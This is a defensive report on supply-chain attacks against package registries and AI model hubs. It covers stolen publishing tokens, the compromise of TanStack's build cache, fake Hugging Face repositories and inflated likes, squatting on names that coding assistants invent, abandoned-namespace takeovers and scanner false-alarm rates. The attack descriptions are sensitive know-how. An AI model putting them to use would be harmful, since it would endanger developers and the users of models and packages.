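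Revoking a stolen token has also become riskier. The worm of 11 May left a program on the victim's machine that checked the stolen GitHub token every minute for up to a day. If the token stopped working, the program deleted the user's home directory. Victims had to remove the program, or at least disconnect the machine, before revoking the token. A hub that revokes tokens in bulk should first check for traps like this and warn the owners if it finds one. However, each minute of delay gives the thief more time to use the token.

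### How trusted publishing works

With trusted publishing, a project doesn't need to store a publishing token at all. PyPI introduced it in April 2023 with PyPI's *Introducing trusted publishers* (2023), and npm and Hugging Face have since adopted it. The registry accepts releases from an approved build system, such as GitHub Actions, a service that tests and packages code on GitHub's machines. The two sides use OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one online service vouch for an identity to another. The exchange goes as follows:

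1. In advance, a maintainer tells the registry which code repository and which workflow may publish the project. A workflow is a file of instructions for the build system.
2. When a release begins, the build system gives the job a signed identity token. The token states facts about the job, known as claims, such as its repository and workflow.
3. The job sends the identity token to the registry. The registry checks the signature to confirm that the token came from the build system.
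4. The registry compares the claims with the maintainer's settings. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* explains that the claims must match the settings exactly.
5. If they match, the registry returns a publishing token, which the job uses to upload the release. On PyPI, this token expires within 15 minutes.

With trusted publishing, a maintainer's laptop holds no publishing token to steal, and a token that leaks into a log soon expires. This helps because careless storage had exposed many tokens. But adopting trusted publishing doesn't disable the older methods. npm continues to accept ordinary tokens until the maintainer selects a setting that forbids them, so an attacker can still take over a package with a token created months earlier.

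PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that approved build systems, which it calls trusted publishers, belong to projects rather than users. When a project removes a maintainer, any build system that person registered can still publish until someone removes it too.

The claims also have to identify the right repository. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that npm relied on a repository's name instead of its permanent ID, which left more than 1,500 packages open to attack until a fix on 2 October 2026. npm now gives a new configuration two days to complete its first release, which ties the configuration to the repository's permanent ID.

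### Attacks through the approved build system

Trusted publishing shows that a release came from the approved build system. In 2026, attackers repeatedly got malicious code into these systems and used them to publish releases.

TanStack, a family of popular JavaScript libraries, automatically tested changes that strangers proposed. Those tests shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the build that made official releases. On 10 May attackers proposed a change, and its test run left tampered files in the cache. Hours later a maintainer's legitimate update started a release build, which restored the files and ran them. The malicious code took the build's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish. npm accepted 84 malicious uploads covering 42 packages in six minutes, although TanStack's publishing step never ran because the tests had failed.

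npm tells maintainers that the tokens in trusted publishing "cannot be extracted or reused". The TanStack attack showed that this is wrong if hostile code is running inside the build. PyPI is more careful, and warns that weaknesses in a workflow can be equivalent to a stolen credential. Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, similarly tells registries in guidance for the Open Source Security Foundation that trusted publishers are "not a panacea".

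A narrower trust setting would probably not have stopped the malicious uploads in the TanStack compromise. Unit 42 blames a setting that trusted the whole repository instead of one workflow on a protected branch, but it also reports that the uploads came from the official release workflow, running on the main branch. Keeping outside contributors' tests away from the release cache would have been more useful, and npm now advises maintainers in its sample configuration never to use caching in release builds.

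In the simpler Red Hat attack, someone used an employee's GitHub account to push malicious code to several repositories without review, then started workflows that published it. A narrower trust setting might have helped, because the code did not come through the normal branches. GitHub also lets a project require approval from named people before a publishing job runs. This requirement would have stopped the release unless the stolen account belonged to one of them.

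The malicious TanStack and Red Hat packages all carried valid provenance, a signed statement of which repository and build process produced a package. npm creates this statement automatically when a public project uses trusted publishing from GitHub or GitLab. Provenance helps against a thief who builds a package on a laptop and uploads it with a stolen token, because that package has either no statement or one that names the wrong source. This protection works only if someone checks the statement and refuses packages without one. Checking would not have stopped the TanStack and Red Hat packages, because the approved systems had built the malware and the statements were therefore true. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes another infected release with valid provenance, from a worm that could also spread through PyPI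 and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language.

Projects still have reason to prefer trusted publishing to stored tokens after these cases. Malicious code inside TanStack's release job could also have read a stored publishing token, which the thief could then have used for weeks. Trusted publishing limited the thief to a few minutes, although that was long enough for the attack to succeed. But maintainers who once had to protect a laptop and an npm account now also have to protect the accounts of everyone with write access to the code, and everything that runs during a release.

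PyPI recommends splitting the release into two jobs. The first builds the package and has no permission to publish. The second only uploads the finished files, so very little code runs with access to the identity token. This would have made the TanStack theft much harder, because the tampered files ran during the build. The attackers could still have altered the package before the second job uploaded it.

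### Asking a person before a release goes out

Staged publishing requires a maintainer to approve a new version before the public can install it. The build system submits the version to a holding area, where the maintainer can inspect or download the files. The maintainer must pass a two-factor check to approve them. npm made staged publishing generally available in May 2026. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining it with trusted publishing, so that the build system can submit versions but not release them.

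Staging would very likely have stopped the TanStack attack before it reached users, because the maintainers would have found dozens of versions waiting for approval after a release that had failed its tests. Staging would also have hindered the Red Hat attackers, since controlling a GitHub account doesn't provide the second factor for an npm account. In the sample Unit 42 examined from that attack, one file had grown from about 200 kilobytes to 4.29 megabytes, which even a hurried reviewer could have noticed.

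But a maintainer can approve a release without looking at it. On npm, one two-factor check can approve up to 100 package versions, according to npm's *Staged publishing*. Large projects probably wouldn't use staging without a shortcut like this, but with it a tired maintainer could release 100 infected versions at once. Attackers who have phished the maintainer's npm login and a current two-factor code might also be able to approve their own release, which is another reason to require passkeys.

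Staging remains optional on npm, but since 3 September 2026 a new trusted publisher can only submit versions for approval unless the maintainer allows it to publish directly. Older configurations keep their existing permissions, and most of the packages that attackers would want use them.

PyPI plans to add a similar preview stage once the Python community has agreed on a standard for it. In the meantime, it has restricted when maintainers can add files to a release, which they used to be able to do at any time. A Python release can contain many files, for different operating systems and versions of Python. Someone with stolen publishing rights could have added a malicious file to a release that people had trusted for years, and it could have reached even careful users who had pinned the version number to avoid unexpected changes.

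In July 2026, PyPI began to reject new files for releases more than 14 days old. It knew of no attack that had added files to an old release, according to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*. Staff first discussed the idea in January 2024, but the discussion stalled because some projects added files to old releases when a new version of Python came out. The compromises of two popular packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, revived the discussion in March 2026. PyPI then found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular projects had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release.

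The rule does not stop an attacker from publishing a new version, which is how all the worms described above have spread. It protects people who stay on old versions, and it spares administrators from sorting good files from bad within a single release. The benefit is modest, but the rule affected very few projects, which PyPI could show because it had counted them before deciding.

### What Hugging Face and ClawHub require

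Hugging Face now offers many of the same protections as the registries but makes few of them compulsory. It launched trusted publishing on 8 June 2026 (Hugging Face, *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). The exchange follows the same steps as on PyPI, and the resulting token can change only one repository. The token lasts one hour (Hugging Face, *Trusted Publishers*), four times PyPI's maximum, perhaps because model weights can take a long time to upload.

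Hugging Face requires the publisher to name a trusted code repository, but only recommends adding a branch and a workflow. If the publisher names only the repository, any workflow in it can update the model, including one that an intruder has just added. Hugging Face's example identifies the repository by name, so unless the hub also checks a permanent ID, it could have the same flaw that npm fixed in October.

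Publishers can also keep using stored tokens. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three types. A read token can only download. A write token can change every repository its owner can change, and works until someone revokes it. A fine-grained token covers only the resources and actions its owner selects. Hugging Face recommends fine-grained tokens for production use and has made them easier to set up (*Fine-Grained Token Presets*, 2026). Paying organisations can refuse the broader types, but Hugging Face accepts all three types by default.

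Hugging Face has a feature worth copying that lets anyone who finds a leaked token submit it for immediate revocation, even without rights over the account. The hub then emails the owner. This is safe enough in most cases because anyone holding the token could already do worse with it. Security firms that find a collection of tokens stolen by a worm can also revoke them in batches.

Login rules are the weakest part. The September 2025 version of Hugging Face's *Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)* describes two-factor login as optional and offers codes from a phone app, which a phishing page can capture. It also lists a personal access token as one way for users who have lost both their password and second factor to prove their identity to support staff. A stolen token might therefore help a thief take over the whole account, a problem similar to the one npm fixed in July 2026. According to Hugging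 Face's *Advanced Security*, an organisation can require two-factor login for all its members only if it pays for a Team or Enterprise plan.

| Protection | npm | PyPI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | Compulsory for maintainers of high-impact packages | Compulsory for everyone | Optional, unless a paying organisation requires it |
| Stored publishing tokens | Allowed, for 90 days at most | Allowed, with long lives | Allowed, until someone revokes them |
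| Trusted publishing | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Approval of each release by a person | Optional, but the default for new trusted publishers | Optional, through the project's build system | Optional, through the publisher's build system |
| Limit on changing old releases | Compulsory; a published version cannot change | Compulsory after 14 days | None, but users can pin an exact revision |

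Account security should not depend on a paid plan, because the people at risk are mostly the model's users, who have no say in what its owner buys. Hugging Face could adopt a staged schedule like npm's from 2022, requiring passkeys first from the owners of its most popular repositories and later, if at all, from everyone else. Because downloads on the hub are so concentrated, the first stage would protect nearly everything that people use.

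Approval before release also suits models, because a maintainer can easily tell whether the team meant to release a new version that afternoon, even if they can't tell from a file of weights whether someone has tampered with it. Approving every upload would be a nuisance for a lab that uploads an unfinished model every hour during training, so the hub could ask for approval only when an upload changes the version that users receive by default.

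PyPI's 14-day rule would help model hubs less, because freezing old revisions wouldn't help Hugging Face users. Those who pin an exact revision already get files that nobody can alter later, and those who don't pin one get whatever the owner uploaded last.

ClawHub requires publishers' GitHub accounts to be a minimum age, which slows down people who create accounts in bulk. The rule is probably worth keeping for that reason, since the Databricks researchers saw several hundred new accounts publishing malicious packages on npm each month. It does not stop hijackers, because a stolen account is usually years older than the minimum, as the accounts used in the Red Hat and ChainDrop attacks probably were.

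Publishers sign in to ClawHub through GitHub, so the security of a ClawHub login also depends on GitHub's rules. In 2023, GitHub began requiring two-factor login for people who contribute code, so many skill publishers should have it. But GitHub still accepts codes from phone apps, and a thief who takes over a GitHub account may gain control of the publisher's skills as well as their code.

ClawHub could reduce that risk by asking for a separate passkey whenever someone updates a skill that already has users. Downloads are less concentrated on ClawHub than on Hugging Face, so starting with the most popular skills would protect fewer people, and the requirement should soon cover all publishers. The burden on most of them would be small, because a skill is usually a few pages of text and the hub could show the maintainer which sentences had changed before asking for approval.

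## Policing names, impersonation and faked popularity

An attacker who can't take over a trusted publisher's account can still imitate the publisher's name. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The genuine repository on Hugging Face is openai/privacy-filter. By 7 May a fake called Open-OSS/privacy-filter had reached first place on the site's trending list and was delivering malware that stole passwords.

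### The fake Privacy Filter

The AI security company HiddenLayer found the fake and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The publisher had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The main addition was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and secretly ran it. On Windows, the command eventually installed a program that collected saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. Because the command was stored on another site, the attacker could change the malware without editing the repository.

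The fake gathered about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. The evidence on the likes is strong, since 657 of the 667 accounts that left them had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads. A genuine download did harm only if the user ran the script on a Windows computer, so the number of victims was probably far below 244,000.

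Hugging Face disabled access to the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. The Hacker News (2026) also covered the case.

A check on names would have found that a new account was using the exact name of a recent OpenAI release. A check on publishers could have shown that the account had copied OpenAI's description but had no link to the company. Honest people also copy names and descriptions when they convert a model to another format, but few of them need visitors to run a script on Windows. A check on the ranking would have found 657 suspicious likes out of 667 before the repository reached first place.

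Some of the accounts that liked the fake also followed a publisher called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories earlier, on 24 April. Several were named after well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. All six contained nearly the same script and fetched their commands from the same address.

### Comparing new names with existing ones

Package registries automatically reject some names that imitate existing ones. npm and PyPI ignore punctuation when they compare a new name with existing ones, so nobody can register a name that differs from a popular one only by a hyphen. PyPI also treats look-alike characters, such as the letter l and the digit 1, as the same.

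To catch misspellings, a registry can calculate the edit distance between two names, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other. For example, the distance between "requets" and "requests" is 1.

The names of the two publishers in the Privacy Filter case can serve as a worked example. If we ignore capitals, "openai" and "open-oss" both begin with "open", which needs no edits, so we only have to compare "ai" and "-oss". Each cell in this table shows the fewest edits needed to turn the letters down to that row into the characters across to that column.

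| | (nothing) | - | o | s | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| i | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The top row counts insertions and the left column counts deletions. Every other cell is the smallest of three values: the cell above plus one (a deletion), the cell to the left plus one (an insertion), or the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus one if the two characters differ. No characters match here, and the bottom right cell gives the distance, 4.

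Flagging new names within one or two edits of an existing name would catch most typosquats but miss Open-OSS. It would also wrongly flag Qwen2.5-3B, which is one edit from Qwen2.5-7B because Alibaba released the same model in several sizes. Raising the limit to four edits would catch Open-OSS, but any two four-letter names are that close, so moderators would get more false alarms than they could handle.

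Comparing the models' names instead of the publishers' would flag both the fake, which matched "privacy-filter" exactly, and honest conversions that keep the original name. Outsiders publish nearly all the GGUF conversions of Qwen models, and they generally need to use the original name so that people can find their versions.

Checks that look beyond spelling can also go wrong. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and used a classifier to judge the packages they recommended. The classifier flagged 179 of 823 recommendations as invented, but half of the flagged names existed on PyPI and had merely looked suspicious. Some of these may well be squats, but others have innocent explanations, such as "skimage", the name programmers use in code to import the legitimate package scikit-image.

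A model hub should therefore question the publisher of a model with a familiar name rather than refuse the upload. It could ask whether the new model derives from the well-known one. Hugging Face already has a metadata field for this, which an honest publisher can fill in within seconds and which gives visitors a link to the original. An impostor who fills it in also gives visitors that link, while an impostor who denies the connection makes a false statement that a moderator can check.

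Official-looking prefixes are easier to police, because a publisher either controls the prefix or doesn't. In June 2026 the security firm Manifold found 23 plugins on ClawHub that used the prefixes @openclaw and @clawhub but belonged to unrelated accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*. All 23 could run code, and one was called @openclaw/security-gate. ClawHub's rules already required the prefix to match the owner, but its software did not enforce this for every plugin, while npm's software enforces it automatically. According to HEAL Security, 15 accounts were involved, and ClawHub had unlisted all 23 plugins by 19 June.

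ClawHub had a warning in February, when someone published a malicious skill called "clawhub". It had 7,743 downloads when a researcher spotted it, according to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, and ClawHub removed it the next day. A hub should reserve its own name, and every prefix that contains it, before it opens to the public.

### Names that coding assistants invent

AI coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker registers one of these names, anyone who follows the advice installs the attacker's code, even without mistyping anything. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

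In the best-known measurement, Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models invented 21.7%. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports an overall rate of 19.7%. The models produced 205,474 different invented names.

Those figures are now out of date, especially for open models. In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same kinds of question to five newer models, then checked their answers against the live registries in November. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, did about as well as the commercial ones. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of all answers contained at least one invented package. Better models have come out since April, so current rates may be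 lower.

All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 of them for PyPI. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' assistants. Churilov's earlier count was 127, but 26 of those names came from correct code that imports a package under a different name from the one it is registered under, as with skimage. A registry that had blocked every name on the first list would have blocked some for no reason.

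Attackers have so far made little use of the opportunity. People registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months, and not all of those registrations were malicious. Churilov's list was accidentally public during that time, but the names on it were taken no faster than unpublished ones, and the data rule out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points. Still, at least 23 of the names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it, and someone registered another with malware after the test. Churilov estimates that collecting invented names on this scale costs about $1,160, so attackers' limited interest probably explains the low numbers better than the cost does.

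Registries could reserve the names that several models invent, since almost nobody has a legitimate use for them yet. A much longer list would be less useful, because 81% of the invented names in the older study were each produced by only one model, and the next version of that model may well invent different ones.

*PackMonitor* proposes that the assistant check package names as the model writes them and rule out any that don't exist. This stops working once an attacker registers one of those names, because the package then exists and passes the check.

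Agent hubs can check earlier. A skill may tell an agent to install a package that the skill's author, or the author's coding assistant, made up. ClawHub once had a scanner that looked for missing packages but has retired it, according to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*. The idea seems worth reviving, because a missing package becomes dangerous once a stranger claims its name. The hub could ask the author to correct the reference before the skill is published.

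### Abandoned names

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of its owner's name and the model's name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that when an owner deleted an account, anyone could register the owner's name, recreate the model's address and upload different files there. Programs that used the old address would then load the new files.

When an account is simply deleted, downloads fail for a while, which gives users a chance to notice. A takeover of the name is much harder to notice when a company has been bought and has moved its models to the buyer's account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, even if the company then deletes its old account. If a stranger registers the old name and uploads a model at the old address, the redirect stops and programs load the stranger's files without interruption.

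Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face, listed models whose owners' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered an abandoned name for each service and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them. When the services deployed these models, the researchers gained access to the environments running them. They then removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that relied on names anyone could claim.

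Google now scans daily for models with missing owners and stops customers from deploying them. This protects Vertex users, but checks by cloud services don't protect developers who download directly from the hub. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the risk remained.

On ClawHub, another publisher can take a skill's name 30 days after its owner deletes it. Names that moderators remove for security reasons do not become free this way. Thirty days is short for a skill that somebody uses once a quarter. The current install command, which OpenClaw's *CLI* documents, takes the owner's name as well as the skill's, so a stranger who takes over the skill's name doesn't automatically receive its old users. But ClawHub's download interface still accepts a skill's name alone, and a tool that relies on the name alone could fetch the stranger's version.

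mctx, a small host for MCP servers, never gives a deleted name to another user. mctx's *Slug Reservation & Cooling-Off Period* explains that former subscribers' software would otherwise keep sending its traffic to whoever held the name next. The original owner can have it back after a week.

Skill directories such as SkillsMP have less control because they link to repositories on other companies' sites, and those companies decide who may hold a name. The *Name Squatting Policy* of GitLab, a code-hosting site similar to GitHub, says that a project doesn't count as data in an account if it has had no activity for two years or more. A finished skill could easily go that long without an update. A directory should therefore record the repository's permanent ID and the exact revision it listed, and suspend the listing if the ID changes. Recording the revision also helps when a publisher sells an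 account, because the ID stays the same but any new content has a new revision number.

### Download counts and rankings

Users who can't tell two similar uploads apart often pick the more popular one, which gives attackers a reason to fake popularity. A researcher named O'Reilly showed that this was possible on ClawHub, then called ClawdHub, by pushing his own test skill past 4,000 downloads. He told The Stack that the hub did not check whether the same person was downloading repeatedly. *Hijacking trust* describes another flaw, found by the security company Silverfort, that let anyone make a skill number one on the site.

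ClawHub now counts each account or internet address at most once an hour. Faking 4,000 downloads would take more than five months from one address but less than two days from 100, so the limit stops little beyond casual cheating. ClawHub's search also weighs download counts on a capped logarithmic scale, so going from 400 to 4,000 downloads helps no more than going from 40 to 400. The scale is probably the better defence, because it reduces the benefit of cheating however many addresses an attacker has.

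Download counts can mislead even without fake users. Tenable's *Download pumping* explains that attackers on npm publish many harmless versions of a package. Mirrors and security scanners then download these versions automatically, so the package looks popular before any person has installed it. A hub could exclude known automated traffic from the public count, though it would never identify all of it.

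### What the remedies cost newcomers

Reserving names protects well-known organisations but shuts out other people with an honest claim to the same word. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes squatters who registered organisations' names on Hugging Face, so there is a good case for reserving the names of major labs. For other names, the hub needs a way to settle disputes. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* accepts evidence such as a project's GitHub history, control of a web domain or a trademark, and says that staff also consider existing use. A student with a two-year-old project may have only the project's history as evidence, so a trademark alone should not be enough to take a name from someone who uses it for something unrelated.

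On a hub with two-part names, permanently retiring a deleted owner's name restricts newcomers very little, because every model name stays available to other owners. The hub could still release the names of accounts that never published anything, and let former owners reclaim theirs after an identity check. ClawHub's 30-day limit is hard to defend because it gives newcomers so little more than permanent retirement would.

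Verifying organisations helps users find the genuine OpenAI account, but many good models come from individuals with no company or web domain, so a hub that hid unverified publishers would lose much of its usefulness. A badge should mean only that the hub has confirmed who controls the account. It can't guarantee that the files are safe, since someone may have hijacked the account.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning an exact revision, which places no burden on newcomers. If a stranger takes over an abandoned name, the pinned revision won't exist in the new repository, so the download fails instead of delivering the stranger's files. However, users miss later corrections until they update the pin. Pinning also doesn't protect someone who chose the wrong repository to begin with. A user who pinned the fake Privacy Filter would have received the same malware every time.

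If unverified publishers had to wait three days to enter the trending list, the fake could not have reached first place in 18 hours. An unknown researcher with an excellent model would lose three days of publicity, but people could still find the model through search or a direct link. Waiting alone is not enough, because a patient attacker can upload early. HiddenLayer found anthfu's six repositories 13 days after their upload. A staff member should also review each unverified repository before it enters the top of the list, starting with the accounts behind its likes. Only a handful of repositories a day would need this review, and an honest newcomer who passed could go on the list at once.

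## Scanning packages and model files

Registries and hubs run scanners, programs that examine uploaded files and flag those that look dangerous, because checks on names and rankings can't show what an upload contains. A hijacked package, for example, keeps its real name, owner and users, so the malicious code may be the only thing wrong with it. Scanners find a great deal of malware, but they also flag harmless files. Because harmless uploads are so much more common than malicious ones, even a fairly accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms.

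### How scanners examine a package

The oldest method is signature matching, which compares a file with known malware, usually by its fingerprint. Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, note that this method is precise but misses new malware, even when it closely resembles known malware. It still catches attackers who publish the same code under many names.

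Static rules look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. They can detect what the code is able to do but can't reliably identify its purpose, because malicious and harmless programs use the same functions. For example, an installer that compiles a component starts other programs, and so does malware that gives an attacker control of the machine.

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detection tools on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular, harmless packages from npm. Packj flags any package that uses functions from a list of 56. It caught 98.7% of the malware but also flagged 6,234 of the harmless packages. GuardDog, which checks whether sensitive data flows to the network, caught 89.9% of the malware and flagged about 180 harmless packages.

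Trial execution runs the upload in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and records what it does. Disguised code is less of a problem because the scanner checks behaviour directly. But it misses code that stays inactive during the trial, such as code that waits for a certain date or kind of machine. Behaviour alone also doesn't establish the code's purpose. When Guo and colleagues used Packj with a trial run, it still flagged 4,656 harmless packages.

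A machine-learned classifier infers rules from labelled examples, and those rules can go out of date. One classifier's detection rate fell from 87% for malware published in 2021 to 39% for malware from 2023. The rate fell because attackers had begun to write shorter, plainer code that looked more like other developers' code, not because they had become more sophisticated.

Scanners based on language models analyze code more as a programmer would. Guo and colleagues tested two that used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI, which had the model assess the code alone and then challenge its own findings of malware, caught 44% of the malware. IntelGuard, which first gave the model similar examples of known malware, caught 94%. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better in both designs, but the gap suggests that a hub should put at least as much effort into deciding what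 to give the model as into choosing the model.

Human reviewers can judge purpose better than any of these tools, but they are slow. To build the benchmark, three experts checked 7,787 package versions that earlier collections had listed as malicious, and rejected 1,367 of them. This took about 287 hours, or just over two minutes per version, even with software pointing them to the suspicious lines. Reviewers who work this way will tend to miss whatever the software doesn't flag.

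In the benchmark, 80.3% of the malware used no technique for avoiding detection. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the lack of compulsory scanning before publication. In 2026, npm announced scanning at publication, so attackers there now have more reason to disguise their code. On average, the tools detected only 52.7% of the malware built to resist analysis.

### Why most alarms can be false

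Suppose a registry receives 10,000 uploads a day and 20 of them are malicious. A scanner that detects 95% of malware will find 19. If it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless uploads, the other 9,980 will produce about 100 false alarms. Only roughly one in six alerts will then be for actual malware.

If the false positive rate falls to 0.1%, there are only about 10 false alarms a day, and two in three alerts are real. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would add only one true alarm a day. An operator choosing between two decent scanners should therefore usually first compare how often each one flags harmless files.

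The table applies the rates from Guo and colleagues' benchmark to the same imaginary registry. The false positive rates follow from their counts.

| Scanner | Malware detected | False positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative scanner | 95% | 1% | 19 | About 100 |
| Illustrative scanner, improved | 95% | 0.1% | 19 | About 10 |
| Packj (list of functions) | 98.7% | 85.5% | 20 | About 8,500 |
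| GuardDog (traces data) | 89.9% | 2.5% | 18 | About 250 |
| SAP (classifier, decision-tree version) | 65.6% | 0.07% | 13 | About 7 |
| IntelGuard (language model with examples) | 93.8% | 1.5% | 19 | About 150 |

In the benchmark, 98% of IntelGuard's alarms were correct, but only about 11% would be in the imaginary registry, because one in 500 packages there is malicious, compared with nearly half in the benchmark. The true figure would probably be somewhat higher, since the benchmark used popular packages, which tend to be large and to set off more false alarms than typical ones.

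Registry administrators have asked for far lower false positive rates than any in the table. In 2022, Vu and colleagues interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and one academic researcher. Administrators were willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. They already spent all of that time removing about 20 malicious packages a week, at roughly a minute each. They considered even a 0.01% false positive rate too high.

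PyPI then had about 20,000 releases a week, so a rate of 0.01% would have meant two false alarms a week. That sounds manageable, and there were only three interviews, so the figure probably shows that volunteers had no time left rather than setting a precise limit. A company with paid moderators can check more alarms. If each alarm took a minute to check, IntelGuard's alarms in the example would take one person just under three hours a day.

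The tools that Vu and colleagues tested flagged between 15% and 97% of harmless packages, far above the administrators' limit, and one produced 124,267 alerts for a single popular package. PyPI built its own malware checks in 2020 but switched them off within about two years. It relied instead on outside researchers, who ran their own scanners, sorted through the false alarms and reported what was left, partly for publicity.

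Scanners have improved since then. *MalGuard* (2025) scanned all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks and flagged 144, of which 113 were malicious. The other 31 were false alarms, about 0.05% of the packages scanned and less than one a day. Most of these were users' test packages, and six were pranks. Since nobody reviewed the packages that *MalGuard* passed, its detection rate in real use is unknown.

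Other scanners still produce many more false positives. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a system whose 219 reports of malicious PyPI packages were all correct, while the tools it was compared with produced over 7,342 false positives in the same period. The researchers checked each report by hand before sending it, so the system's accuracy was only partly responsible for this result.

Running several scanners can add little accuracy over running one good one. Guo and colleagues' best combination classified 97.2% of packages correctly, compared with 96.3% for IntelGuard alone, and adding a noisy tool to a good one could make the result worse. A hub short of staff may do better with a scanner that ranks uploads, so that moderators can review the most suspicious ones first and stop when they run out of time. EMPHunter, which ranks packages by how unusual their install scripts are,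 put the malicious package among the top 10 of 112 in 80% of tests. It can't detect the 18% of malicious versions that declare no install script.

### How Hugging Face scans model files

The same problem of purpose is harder with model files, because a pickle file rebuilds an object by running a small program. Python runs this program using a stack, a pile of values with the newest on top. To rebuild a table of weights, one instruction puts a table-building function on the stack, and others add the table's size and the location of its numbers. Another instruction takes these off the stack, calls the function and puts the finished table on the stack. When the program ends, the value on top is the model.

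A scanner can list the functions that a pickle would call without running them. The list isn't enough to tell whether the file is dangerous, because harmless models need some of the same functions as malicious ones. JFrog (2025), a security company that sells a model scanner, gives the example of a general-purpose Python function that image-recognition models often use to look up their own parts. Attackers use it too, and scanners that flag every use produce many false alarms.

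Hugging Face scans every file each time a publisher saves a change, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page. It uses several scanners with different purposes:

- ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, looks for ordinary malware. It doesn't cover attacks through pickle.
- PickleScan, which Hugging Face developed with Microsoft, lists the functions that a pickle imports and highlights the suspicious ones.
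- Guardian, from the security company Protect AI, covers more formats and treats any code that runs automatically as unsafe, whatever its purpose.
- JFrog's scanner extracts the code and tries to work out whether it does harm.
- VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus engines, has supplied results since October 2025, as VirusTotal (2025) announced.

Guardian and JFrog can both be right when they disagree about a file, because one reports that code can run and the other reports that the code is harmful. Visitors see the scan results beside each file, and a general warning if any scanner has marked a file unsafe. A file with no badge may still be in the queue, or its scan may have failed.

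Some scanners have given reassuring labels to files they couldn't scan. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that for file formats the scanners didn't support, Protect AI's result read "No issue" and JFrog's read "not a model". "Not scanned" would have been more accurate. *Beyond F1* (2026), a test design for model scanners, makes the same distinction by recording whether a scanner reached a usable judgment before checking whether the judgment was right.

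### How many flagged models are attacks

Published counts of dangerous models differ enormously, mainly because they count different things.

| Source | What it covered | Flagged | Confirmed as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models | No figure |
| JFrog, March 2025 | Models marked "unsafe" by pickle scanning | All of them | Less than 4% |
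| Qin and colleagues, 2026 | 8,859 scanned pickle files in popular new repositories | 21 "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution" | None of the 21 |
| Ali and Case, 2026 | 145,000 new models on three hubs | 41 | 41, including two real-world malware samples |

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports the largest number. That number includes unsafe and suspicious findings of every kind, so it is closer to a count of models that could run code than of attacks. JFrog's figure suggests that few of the flagged pickle files were harmful, though JFrog was also advertising a product that promised to remove false alarms.

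*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support. It covers repositories created in the year to June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Hugging Face had marked 21 of their pickle files "unsafe", and the paper treats all 21 as harmless. A further 34% of the pickle files, including some from NVIDIA, were labelled "caution". Users are unlikely to investigate a warning that common. In a separate test, PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models.

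Attackers do upload malicious models. According to heise online's *Hugging Face* report, the security firm ReversingLabs found models that opened a connection through which an attacker could control the user's machine. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the Hugging Face models they tested. They describe two as real-world malware, so most of the others were probably tests or demonstrations. One of the two had been online undetected for three days and had 108 downloads.

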